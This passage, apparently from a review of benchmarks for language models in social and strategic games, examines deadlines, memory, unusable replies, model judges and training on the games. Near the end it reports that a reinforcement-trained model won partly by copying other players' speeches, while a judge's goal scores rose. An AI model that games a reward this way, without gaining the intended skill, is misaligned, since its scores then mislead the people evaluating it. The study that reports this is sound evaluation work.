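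The models cooperated in 94.5% of moves in the first two rounds and 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15. These figures exclude moves that the software filled in for unusable replies, which the next section covers. This cooperation is compatible with sound reasoning under the corrected description, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun now report it as a behavioral finding without a theoretical benchmark. Under the original description, it would have been a large departure from the theory, which a reader might have attributed to trust or to a failure to reason backward.

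People who know which round is last tend to stop cooperating as it approaches. These models could not have known that round 15 was the last, so we also can't tell from their steady cooperation at the end whether they would have stopped cooperating if they had known.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun argue that the game still tests whether models can manage a relationship, because lasting cooperation requires a model to predict whether its partner will reciprocate. But a model that always cooperates would also do well with cooperative partners. Pairing each model with a programmed partner that defects in, say, round 6 would show which models respond to the defection.

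A designer who wants to study how the horizon affects play could run the same game in three versions. In the first, the players know that there are 15 rounds. In the second, they know the chance of the game ending after each round. In the third, they know nothing about when it will end. A model that cooperates 90% of the time in all three is probably ignoring the horizon.

### Turn limits and clock time

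Agents can count turns by reading the conversation, but seconds are harder to track. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested how much this matters in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, where two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate who had to agree on seven topics, including salary, vacation and starting date. Each had a private table of points and another option worth 4,500 points.

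Most of the tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT when the study began in late 2025. With a limit of 5 to 9 turns, the model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. In the 5 that failed, an agent deliberately took its other option before the turns ran out.

The researchers then replaced the turn limit with a deadline of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message was timed as if spoken at 150 words a minute, so a typical message of 93 words took 37 seconds. Both agents knew this rule and the total time, but they had no clock. In a second version, every message came with the number of seconds left.

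| Deadline | Deals when agents know only the total time | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

The countdown mainly affected how readily the agents accepted offers, making the odds of accepting a given offer more than six times as high. First offers were similarly good with and without it, worth about 20,000 points on average to the two sides together, more than twice the value of their other options. Agents without the countdown also exchanged enough messages to reach a deal, averaging 6.7, more than they needed under the 5-turn limit.

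Sehgal and colleagues also tried three other remedies. The first added a line to every message saying that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. This produced even more deals than the countdown, although the line didn't give the time left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest can evidently hurry when prompted, so not knowing how many seconds remain is only part of its difficulty.

The other two remedies were a reminder of the total time in every turn and an instruction to estimate the time left before acting. The researchers compared each with new runs of the two original versions:

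| Model | Remedy | Deals without it | Deals with it | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Reminder of total time | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminder of total time | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Reminder of total time | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Estimate the time left | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Estimate the time left | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
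| GPT-5-mini | Estimate the time left | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Instructing models to estimate the time worked better than a countdown for one model, less well for another and not at all for the third. The instruction hurt GPT-5-mini's results even when messages no longer used up speaking time. With a 240-second deadline, its deal rate was 98% without the instruction and 21% with it.

The gap between the 4% under deadlines and the 99% under turn limits can't all be attributed to a poor sense of time. Sehgal and colleagues call the comparison "a diagnostic contrast rather than a matched counterfactual". A turn limit removes the need to estimate time, but it also means that a long message uses up no more of the limit than a short one, and it changes which strategies make sense. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people would do with a deadline and no clock.

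The time long messages take may explain some of the other models' results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning made no deals, with or without a countdown, and the researchers suspect that it bargains poorly. But its messages averaged more than 200 words, or about 80 seconds each, so a negotiation had room for only about three. GPT-5.1, a different version from the one in ChatGPT, wrote equally long messages and closed 0.3% of negotiations when there was no countdown. Under this deadline, a model's score depends heavily on whether it keeps its messages short.

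For the chair negotiation, a turn cap is the better choice if the benchmark is meant to compare bargaining skill. A deadline is appropriate for an assistant that will negotiate by phone, and the benchmark should test it both with and without a visible clock. If a model does well only when it can see the clock, the company using it can provide one.

### Do longer games separate models better?

In SocialGym, the ratings of the ten models are further apart in games with longer horizons. He et al. rated the models separately on three groups of games. The standard deviation of the ratings was 26 points for single-round games, 53 for games with a fixed number of rounds and 89 for open-ended games, most of which run until enough players have been eliminated. Ratings from open-ended games also agreed best with the overall ranking. They clearly separated 37 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order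 as the full tournament, compared with 16 for fixed-round games and 10 for single-round games.

The three groups contain different games, so the comparison can't show that the horizon causes the spread, though longer games may give a better player more chances to use its skill. The fixed-round group includes Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Minority Game, in which players try to pick the less popular option. Random play is an equilibrium in both, so an excellent player can't do much better than a random one. The open-ended group includes Werewolf, Undercover and Survivor, which depend on long conversations.

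Removing discussion from the Werewolf games shrank the gap between the highest and lowest ratings from 725 points to 232, which suggests how much conversation contributes to it. The games still ended by elimination, so that stopping rule alone can't account for most of the original gap.

The single-round group includes Chameleon and Insider, which favor different models. GPT-5-mini put 82% of its votes on the hidden opponent in Chameleon but 27% in Insider, while Qwen3-1.7B's figures were 20% and 75%. Combining such games pulls the models' ratings together, even if each game separates them well. The group also has few games, which keeps its ratings closer to 1000.

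The fixed-round games do distinguish between models, but often in a different order from the overall ranking. They clearly separated 28 pairs of models, and 12 of those pairs were in the reverse of their overall order. These games may be testing other skills, and the difference doesn't make them worse tests.

To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to vary it within one game. SocialGym's Bargaining game would be a good candidate. The same models could play one version with a single round, one with the usual ten, and one with a 10% chance of ending after each round. Each version would need the same number of episodes, and the players would need to know which version they were playing.

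## Memory, reply limits and unusable moves

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In round 5, the buyer of the chair can use the seller's asking price from round 1 only if the software includes it in the prompt. The designer decides how much of this record-keeping the software does and how much is left to the model.

Suppose the seller is TERMS-Bench's program without its random noise. It asks for 90 dollars, then 84.80, then 80.95, each time moving 26% of the way to its limit of 70. A buyer who guesses that the fraction is constant can work out the limit $r$ from three prices in a row:

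$$r = \frac{p_1 p_3 - p_2^2}{p_1 + p_3 - 2p_2} \approx 70.$$

Two prices are not enough to work out a seller's limit. A seller who drops from 84.80 to 80.95 could have a limit of 70 and be moving 26% of the way to it, or have a limit of 50 and be moving about 11% of the way.

| What the prompt contains | What the software does for the buyer | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Keeps every price | Find the right prices and reason from them |
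| Recent window, such as the last two prices | Keeps the newest messages and drops the rest | Bargain on partial evidence |
| Summary by another model | Decides what mattered | Use what the summary contains |
| Private notes | Stores what the buyer writes | Notice what will matter, write it down and use it later |
| Memory from earlier episodes | Stores old records or lessons | Draw lessons and judge when they apply |

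SocialGym gives each player the log of all messages it was allowed to see. If a villager ignores an accusation from the previous day, the accusation was in its prompt, so the failure lies in how the model used it. Failures are harder to trace when another model summarizes the log. A summary such as "the seller has come down from 90 to about 81" omits the middle price, and the buyer then loses surplus because of what the other model left out. To measure how well a model takes notes, a designer can run the same negotiations once with the full transcript and once with only the model's notes, and compare the surplus.

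### Lessons from earlier games

In one example of memory carried between episodes, GPT-5-mini wrote strategy guides after playing against itself. He et al. compared these guides, which they call playbooks, with other kinds of advice in Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance. Again, only one side in each game read the advice. The table gives the average change in Elo rating, with 95% intervals, over 60 games per side of each game.

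| What the model wrote the advice from | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the same game | +51 (16 to 90) | +22 (−9 to 55) |
| Records of all the games, pooled | −25 (−64 to 16) | −21 (−69 to 16) |
| Records of the other games only | −13 (−51 to 24) | −45 (−88 to −7) |
| Its latest losses, one short lesson each | +19 (−18 to 57) | +9 (−35 to 50) |
| The rules alone, with two revisions | −157 (−208 to −106) | +16 (−22 to 55) |
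| Nothing but general knowledge | −17 (−53 to 19) | −18 (−59 to 24) |

GPT-5-mini's 51-point gain comes almost entirely from Werewolf. In the other two games, no side's win rate changed by more than about four percentage points. The general advice was about as long as the playbooks and had no clear effect, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the gain.

The instructions asked for lessons that would apply beyond any one game, but playbooks written from other games gave no clear benefit, and Qwen3-32B's made it play worse. The models seem to have carried over knowledge of a particular game more than general social skill. Further practice didn't add to it either. After three more rounds of ten games and a revision, GPT-5-mini's average gain was between 0 and 19 points.

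The playbook written from the rules alone contained plausible advice that failed. For Werewolf, it recommended probe votes, in which a player announces a vote to see who defends the target. Villagers who read the playbook cast 48% of their votes for a werewolf, down from 68%. When the werewolves read it, both of them called for probe votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the villagers cast 82% of their votes against them. For Resistance, the playbook recommended that Spies sabotage every mission that included both of them. This exposed both Spies, and they won 1 game out of 60. That result alone accounts for more than half of the average loss.

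Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about memory from these results. First, the model that wrote a playbook from game records saw every role's hidden moves, which no player could see during the game. The experiment therefore tests learning from a fully revealed record, which is easier than learning from one player's experience. Second, in the test with lessons from recent losses, the model updated its lessons between evaluation games, so the 60 games were not independent, and a bad early lesson could affect several later results. A benchmark with this kind of memory should repeat the whole sequence of games several times and treat each sequence as one observation.

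### Suppliers who come back

Zhang and colleagues added a multi-period mode to TERMS-Bench, in which a model buys from or sells to a series of counterparts and keeps both its cash and its beliefs about each supplier. If $C_t$ is the balance after period $t$ and $\Pi_t$ the profit from that period's negotiation, then

$$C_t = C_{t-1} + \Pi_t - (b + r R_t),$$

where $b$ is a fixed cost per period, $R_t$ is the number of rounds played and $r$ is here the cost of each round. A session ends early if the balance falls below zero.

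Seven models played as merchants. The best five survived every session, with average final balances between 380 and 443 dollars. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its four sessions and averaged 110 dollars, while GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions and averaged about 21. The strongest model's balance was about 21 times the weakest's, although their overall surplus shares in single negotiations differed by a factor of only 3.7. Zhang and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate and lead to bankruptcy.

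Accumulation is part of the reason, but fixed costs alone can also widen such ratios. Suppose a shop buys one chair a week for ten weeks from a seller who never accepts less than 70 dollars, and each chair is worth 90 dollars to the shop. A buyer without memory pays 80 dollars every week and gains 100 dollars in total. A buyer with memory pays 80 dollars for the first two weeks and 72 after that, and gains 164 dollars. If the shop also has fixed costs of 8 dollars a week, the gains fall to 20 and 84 dollars. The ratio between them rises from 1.6 to 4.2, although the difference is 64 dollars in both cases.

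A final balance therefore can't show how much a model gained from remembering. The benchmark has an optional measure of this gain, called the memory premium. The chair example suggests calculating such a figure by running each session twice, once with the beliefs carried over and once with them erased, and taking the difference between the final balances. The supplier's limit has to persist between periods, or there is nothing useful to remember.

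Knowledge must also help in the test. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), which studies single agents in small puzzle worlds, sets two conditions: an agent that knows the hidden rules must succeed, and an agent that knows nothing must fail on its first attempt. GPT-4o-mini would not meet the first condition in the chair negotiation. It did no better in TERMS-Bench when it knew the counterpart's limit, so a memory premium near zero would be weak evidence about its memory.

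### Keeping a plan as a team

When several agents share a task, each has to remember the plan and keep track of what the others have done. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have 25 rounds to make a magic staff. The staff takes five sticks and a bead, and a log yields four sticks, so the lumberjack has to deliver two logs. Each agent makes one move per round and can't see what the others see.

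The paper's abstract describes tasks of more than 50 rounds, but the round limits range from 25 to 55 and average 38. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four main models, completed 52.0% of the tasks and used 26.4 rounds on average. The results are therefore mostly about plans that have to last for 20 or 30 rounds. All four models are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026.

The prompt contains the agent's current surroundings, the chat so far, and a document with recipes and locations. The chat is the agent's only record of earlier rounds, so a team that wants to keep a plan has to write it there. The document supplies much of the agent's knowledge, and removing it lowered Gemini's success rate from 54.3% to 29.4% on a subset of 35 tasks.

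Shu and colleagues also turned off the chat and gave the agents a plan written by people. The agents completed 17.6% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% when they had neither chat nor plan. The researchers suggest that agents who can't talk can't repair a plan when something goes wrong, and get stuck waiting for one another. That is plausible, but the percentages match 6 of 34 tasks and 8 of 35, a difference of about two tasks. The benefit of communication is much clearer, since agents with the ordinary chat succeeded more than twice as often.

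The paper lists failure to maintain shared plans among the models' main weaknesses, but its experiments offer little direct evidence of this. Cutting the limit from 50 rounds to 10 lowered success from 54.3% to 37.1%. Teams with the 50-round limit used 18.8 rounds on average, so the 10-round limit probably stopped many teams before they could finish.

The researchers also sorted 61 errors in Gemini's messages into six types. The most common, with 23 cases, was a stale or redundant message, such as asking whether the wizard had the sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. The agent may have forgotten this, or may never have been told. A better test of memory would add idle rounds between agreeing on a plan and carrying it out, which would lengthen the delay without changing the work.

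### When the software can't use a reply

A model can return an empty reply, one that breaks off in the middle, or a complete one that breaks the rules, such as a bid outside the permitted range. The environment needs a move in order to continue, and it has four main options:

| Response | In the chair negotiation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The software asks the buyer again | Hides unreliability unless the benchmark counts retries |
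| Forfeit | The negotiation ends without a deal | Makes one bad reply as costly as a failed negotiation |
| Skip | The turn passes to the seller | Costs the buyer a round |
| Default move | The software repeats the buyer's last offer | Credits the buyer with a decision it didn't make |

How a benchmark handles unusable replies matters even when they are rare. If 5% of a model's replies are unusable, at random, and a single one forfeits the negotiation, the model will forfeit about 40% of negotiations in which it has to reply ten times. Allowing one retry per reply reduces the forfeits to about 2.5%. But a retry doesn't help if the cause persists, for example if the reply limit is too short for the model's reasoning.

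A default move that repeats the last offer can help an agent whose replies fail, because holding firm is often a good strategy. If a buyer opened at 75 dollars and all its later replies failed, it would still get the chair for 75 from any seller who eventually came down that far.

How a benchmark handles a failure should also depend on its cause. In SocialGym, a reply that the software can't parse counts as the model's move, and the player does nothing that turn. If the request to the model's provider fails, the software retries it and replays the episode, so the error doesn't count against the model. Zhang and colleagues count illegal moves separately, so readers can tell a model that bargains badly from one that breaks the rules.

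### An audit of empty replies

Default moves can do a lot of damage, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun discovered when they checked the first version of their paper against the raw replies. Seven models had played 1,855 games of five kinds, and each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), including hidden reasoning. Some models used up the limit before they began to write an answer, and the software filled in a fixed move without marking it as a default.

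One of the games, Strategic Claim, is a simple bluffing game. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and in a tie each player earns 1. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. If the challenger catches a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the claim was honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2.

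Of Kimi K2's 1,280 replies in this game, 1,274 were empty, as were 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. For each empty reply, the software recorded a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5. A claim of 1 is legal only for a player who holds a 1, so this default broke the game's rules five times out of six.

Other games had other defaults, so the same failure made Kimi K2 look like three different players:

| Game | Default move | Share of Kimi K2's moves | Apparent behavior |
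|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | Claim 1, challenge at 5 or above | 99.5% | Never bluffs |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | Exploits cooperative partners |
| Sealed-bid auction | Bid half of the item's value | 88.8% | Bids exactly as theory recommends |

Kimi K2 won all its prisoner's dilemma games against other models, and the first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing". Pechon-Elkins and Chun have since withdrawn their whole profile of the model.

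Truncated replies also caused errors, because the software searched the unfinished text for something that looked like a move. In a word game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves were fragments that this search had picked up.

The corrected analysis counts a move only if it matches what the raw reply contains, and it drops a model from a game if fewer than half of its moves pass. This changed the ratings of the models that had answered properly, because many of their wins had come against opponents that weren't really playing. Their Strategic Claim ratings had been 43 to 176 points too high:

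| Model | Strategic Claim, as recorded | Strategic Claim, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1720 | 1562 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1693 | 1517 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1656 | 1507 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1574 | 1426 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1530 | 1488 |

Some of this drop occurs because removing two models from the bottom of the pool lowers the ratings of the rest. The changes in the gaps between models matter more. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 44 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62 points ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defaults had lowered the other models' ratings by nearly equal amounts, between 116 and 144 points, so they barely affected how those models compared with one another.

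The headline result in the paper's first version was a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in Strategic Claim and in a game about judging how confident a partner is, interpreted as a trade-off between empathy and skill in adversarial play. With a better rating method, the correlation was −0.81. Only four models had enough valid moves in both games, and for them the correlation was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect rank correlation in either direction would have a 2 in 24 (8.3%) probability of arising by chance. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that their data can neither establish nor refute the trade-off.

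They also withdrew a claim that the models learned to bluff at the theoretically correct rate. The first version put that rate at 34% for players holding 1, 2 or 3. But that figure came from payoffs that the game didn't use. In the equilibrium they have now calculated, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest, so the rate is two thirds. One in three claims of 6 is then a bluff, and a challenger gains nothing on average:

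$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = 0.$$

Between 48% and 64% of real replies were bluffs, depending on the round. None of the default moves was a bluff, so they lowered the recorded rate to about 34% in the last rounds, which happened to match the mistaken target.

A designer can catch this kind of error before testing any models by entering a player that always returns an empty reply. If that player wins games or earns a respectable rating, its results come from the default move that replaces each empty reply. During testing, the benchmark should store every raw reply and publish the share of usable moves for each model in each game. For models that reason before answering, the designer should set the reply limit high enough for both the reasoning and the answer.

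### The same game in other words

Even when every reply is usable, a model's behavior may depend on how the prompt describes the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku play Strategic Claim against themselves with three descriptions of the same rules and payoffs. The original told the game as a story of claims and challenges, a formal version described it in academic terms, and a minimal version gave only the payoffs. Each model played ten games with each description. The table shows how often players holding 1, 2 or 3 bluffed:

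| Description | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Minimal | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The first version of the paper reported no bluffing under the two new descriptions because the software had not saved the field that the analysis read in those games. The analysis code turned the missing data into zeros, another silent default like the one in the game. The replies were fine, with one invalid move in 1,200.

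With the original wording, Claude Haiku bluffs far more than GPT-4o-mini. With the other two wordings, GPT-4o-mini bluffs slightly more, by a margin that could be due to chance. A bluff rate measured with one description may therefore depend as much on the wording as on the model.

The researchers point out two differences between the descriptions that could explain GPT-4o-mini's change. Only the original description uses the word "bluff" and gives an example of one, which may have made the model more cautious. The other two descriptions show the range of legal claims in every round, for example 2 to 6 for a player holding a 2, which draws attention to the option of claiming a higher number. The original gives the range as 1 to 6 and mentions the minimum only in the text.

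Separating these explanations would take four versions of the prompt, covering every combination of including or omitting the word "bluff" and the current range. The chair negotiation needs a similar check. If a buyer offers much less when the instructions describe the task as "haggling" than as "agreeing on a price", the benchmark should use both wordings and report both results.

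## What the scores show about competence

Suppose the buyer gets the chair for 76 dollars. A program can calculate from the price that the buyer gained 14 of the 20 dollars at stake. A language model acting as judge could read the conversation and give the buyer 8 out of 10 for reaching its goal. A human seller could say whether they would deal with this buyer again. The designer could also measure the buyer's conduct, such as how much it raised each offer and whether it mentioned its limit.

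| Source of the score | What it can measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Who won, or how much each agent gained | A win through luck or an opponent's quirk counts like any other |
| Model judge | Qualities without a formula, such as tact | The judge may have biases or simply favor the winner |
| Human ratings | How the agent comes across to people | People are expensive and often disagree |
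| Conduct measures | What the agent did on the way to the result | The behavior may not matter for the goal |

Scores computed from rules can be wrong if the code has errors. The *Changelog* (2026) of Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for the party game Blood on the Clocktower, lists a fix for a bug that cleared a poison effect too early and ended some games incorrectly. Measures of conduct need checking too. SocialGym's software counts a leak in Chameleon whenever a Citizen says the secret word during the discussion. He et al. read 40 of these games and found 4 in which the player had only mentioned the word as one possibility.

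### A judge that knows who won

He and colleagues also tested whether a model judge's scores agree with the results decided by the games' rules. Qwen3.8-27B read the transcripts of all 4,588 tournament episodes and scored every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. For the 18 competitive games, they then compared every pair of players who finished the same episode with different results, 15,501 pairs in all. A pair counted as 1 if the judge gave the more successful player the higher average score, as one half if the scores were equal, and as 0 otherwise.

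The average was 92.5%. The ranking of models by the judge's average score had a 0.98 correlation with the Elo ranking.

But the transcripts the judge scored include the outcome, and one of the seven dimensions is goal completion, which in a game is almost the same as winning. Without that dimension, agreement falls to 81.0% and the correlation between rankings to 0.95. Even these figures may be too high, since the outcome may also lead the judge to rate the winner as more believable. Scoring transcripts that stop before the result would show how much of the agreement comes from the play itself.

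These ten models are also fairly easy to rank, because they differ widely in size and each played more than 1,200 episodes, which averages out most of the noise. Even MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning without any social interaction, has a correlation of 0.79 with the Elo ranking.

The transcript of an open-ended conversation doesn't show who won. When SOTOPIA's two campers argue over the blanket, the judge has to decide whether the one who gave it up was being generous or failed to stand up for itself. The games also left two of the seven dimensions almost untested. Nearly every player scored 0 for social rules, because lying in a game breaks no norm, and close to 0 for material benefits. A judge could rate both dimensions poorly in ordinary conversation and still do well on this check. To validate a judge for open-ended conversation, researchers need ratings from people,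 ideally including those who talked to the agent.

Judges can also disagree with each other when no rule determines the score. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) had two models rate players' influence, planning and learning from 0 to 3. Across 25,847 pairs of ratings, the two judges gave the same score 54% of the time and differed by at least two points 19% of the time. If both had picked scores at random, the figures would have been 25% and 37.5%.

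### Is there one social skill?

If a single skill lay behind all social interaction, a model that did well in one kind of game would do well in the others. He and colleagues compared SocialGym's ratings with outside tests and found different patterns for different games. FANToM asks what the characters in a conversation know and believe, and PrivacyLens tests whether a model recognizes when it shouldn't share private information. The table shows rank correlations across the ten models:

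| SocialGym measure | MMLU-Pro | FANToM | PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Rating in matrix games | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Rating in economic games | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Keeping the word out of Chameleon clues | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Keeping the location secret in Spyfall | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Judge's rating of secret keeping | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

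The range of 0.34 to 0.51 covers both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, another test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Models with more general knowledge and better theory-of-mind scores tend to win hidden-role games, but general knowledge doesn't predict which models win economic games. Secret keeping correlates more with theory-of-mind and privacy scores than with general knowledge, so a model can be strong overall and still give away secrets.

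Ten models are a small sample for claims like these. With so few, chance alone would produce a rank correlation as large as about 0.65 5% of the time, so the 0.61 between economic games and PrivacyLens may be due to chance. A measured correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96. The models also come from only three developers, and the three Gemma models have the top three scores on PrivacyLens, so some of these correlations may reflect how each developer trains its models.

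Small scoring choices can also change the results. Scores on a second privacy test, ConfAIde, correlated with the three measures of secret keeping at −0.32, 0.09 and −0.56. He and colleagues found that the test counted a leak whenever a model named the person with the secret, even in a note explaining how its reply protected that person. When they scored only the reply, the correlations became 0.37, 0.73 and 0.19. The correction is sensible, but they made it after seeing the results.

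The smaller families of games also give less reliable rankings. To measure reliability, the researchers split each family's episodes into random halves, ranked the models on each half, and compared the two rankings, with an adjustment for the smaller samples. Reliability was between 0.89 and 0.94 for the matrix, bluffing and hidden-role games, 0.68 for the economic games, and 0.55 for games of shifting alliances. If a family's ranking were just the overall ranking plus noise, its correlation with the overall ranking should be about

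$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

For the economic games, Bargaining and the card-trading game Bohnanza, this gives 0.82, far above their actual correlation of 0.04, so noise alone doesn't explain why they rank the models differently. But the only clear differences in these games are between GPT-5-mini and the other nine models, so the economic correlations in the table depend heavily on the order of nine models that are nearly tied.

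Shoresh and colleagues tested the idea of a single skill more directly. Eight models played 928 games of five kinds, including forming a coalition and sharing a fishery. The researchers measured how well different ratings predicted which of two players would do better, using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. One rating per model scored 0.67. Adjusting for each kind of game raised this only to 0.69, and giving each model up to seven hidden traits never raised it above 0.70. They conclude that a general factor exists but separates the models only modestly.

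The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Players in the games of Shoresh and colleagues talk before every move, and the differences between models shrank when the researchers removed the talking. In SocialGym, model rankings in the games with free conversation nearly match those for the whole tournament (0.98), while rankings in the games with no communication match them much less closely (0.59). The ability that carries over between games may therefore be skill in conversation. However, six of SocialGym's ten conversation games also have hidden roles, so these data can't fully separate the effect of conversation from that of hidden roles.

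### Predicting the winner from conduct

Shoresh and colleagues also asked which kinds of conduct go with success. In each round of their games, players talk in pairs, privately predict what the others will do, and then act at the same time. This gave the researchers seven measures for each player:

- how accurately it predicted the others, and how accurately they predicted it
- how much it influenced the others, and how much they influenced it
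- how much its actions cost the others
- how far it planned ahead, and how well it learned from earlier rounds

Differences in these measures predicted which player did better, with an AUC of 0.75, or 0.82 when each game had its own weights. The researchers tested the predictions on models they hadn't used to choose the weights, so the result doesn't depend on recognizing particular models. Influence and being predictable were most strongly associated with success. Planning and predicting others were least associated with it, which Shoresh and colleagues find surprising. They suggest that talking, influencing events and adapting may work better than overthinking.

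That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The conduct and the result come from the same game, so the 0.82 describes how winners behaved without showing that the behavior made them win. In the fishery, for example, the harm a player does to others is the share of the fish it takes, which is close to its score. A player may also be predictable because the others have already agreed to its plan. The low weight for predicting others could just mean that the models were all about equally good at it.

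A stronger test would measure conduct in one set of games and use it to predict results in another. This would work only if models behave consistently across games, which they do to a limited extent. The average correlation between a model's conduct in different games was 0.27, compared with about zero between different models in the same game.

### Failures and successes that aren't social

An agent can score poorly in a social game because of difficulties unrelated to other people. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to deal with this problem, and it resembles the video game Among Us. Crewmates walk through a grid of rooms completing tasks, hidden impostors sabotage the tasks and kill crewmates, and everyone votes on whom to remove. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or by voting out every impostor. Crewmates who keep walking into walls will probably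 lose, however well they judge the other players.

In a test with seven crewmates and no impostors, even the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, completed only about half of its tasks. With help from a *Planning Oracle*, a program that works out the shortest route and suggests the next move, it completed every task. The other models also improved but still left some tasks unfinished.

In the main tournament, five crewmates played against two impostors with the oracle switched on, and the impostors won about 92.7% of the time. Shindo and colleagues attribute this mainly to crewmates running out of time to finish their tasks. The win rate therefore still reflects navigation as well as social reasoning, even with the oracle on. They also acknowledge that game settings, such as how often impostors may kill, could explain part of the imbalance.

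Votes are a cleaner measure. Crewmates voted for an impostor 29.9% of the time, while a random choice among the six other players would succeed 33% of the time. Shindo and colleagues conclude that the models can't detect deception and that navigation isn't the reason. Their evidence is that increasing the number of rooms from 4 to 16 lowered task performance from 0.46 to 0.30 but left voting accuracy at around 33%. But accuracy that is already at chance is unlikely to fall much further, so this comparison can't rule out navigation as a cause.

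The crewmates may also have had little evidence. They can't talk to one another, and in 15.7% of votes they had no direct evidence about anyone. A designer could write a program that works out the best possible vote from what each crewmate saw. The models found an impostor 30% of the time, which would be a small failure if the program managed 40% and a serious one if it managed 90%. All the models tested are open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

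An unrelated weakness can look like social skill. In Insider, Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens identify the Insider far more often than GPT-5-mini's do, because Qwen's Citizens are bad at finding the secret word. Only 16% of their yes-or-no questions get a yes, compared with 39% to 71% for the other models, so the Insider usually has to name the word, which reveals its role. GPT-5-mini's Citizens find the word together, so a correct guess doesn't show who the Insider is.

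### What practice does to a score

A model can also score well because it has been trained on the test. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three of SocialGym's hidden-role games (Werewolf, Undercover and Insider) and held out the other three for testing. The model first learned to imitate winning moves by three stronger models. It then played about 52,000 games over 180 rounds of reinforcement learning, with a main reward for winning and a penalty for replies the software couldn't parse. The model held one seat, earlier versions of it filled the rest of its team, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side.

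The table shows win rates against Gemma-3-27B, with GPT-5-mini for comparison:

| Player | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a strategy playbook by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 rounds of practice | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 rounds of practice | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.4% | 56.1% |

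Practice helped on the held-out games, while imitation barely did, so some of what the model learned carries over to new games. How much carries over is less certain, because the researchers report the version after 180 rounds for doing best on the held-out games, so those games are no longer an independent test. When they repeated the run, the held-out win rate reached 51.4% after 60 rounds and fell to 38.1% after 180. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training, all evaluated at a fixed point, averaged 45.8%, about 7 points above the untrained model, compared with 16 for the selected version.

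Part of the improvement also depended on the opponent. When the model played the hidden side, practice raised its win rate against Gemma from 51.9% to 74.4% across the six games. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training, the rate stayed at 37.5%. When it played the majority side, its win rate rose by about 16 points against both opponents. The model seems to have learned a general skill at finding hidden players, while what it learned about deception seems mostly specific to Gemma.

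Win rates also don't show how the model won. Halfway through training, about half of its speeches were near copies of something another player had said. In one game of Werewolf, the Seer accused two players of pushing to have Shirley targeted. The other villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself in the third person. They all voted for the same werewolf and won. However, believability scores from a model judge using SOTOPIA's dimensions fell from 6.5 to 5.5 as the copying spread and recovered when it declined, while the judge's scores for goal completion rose.

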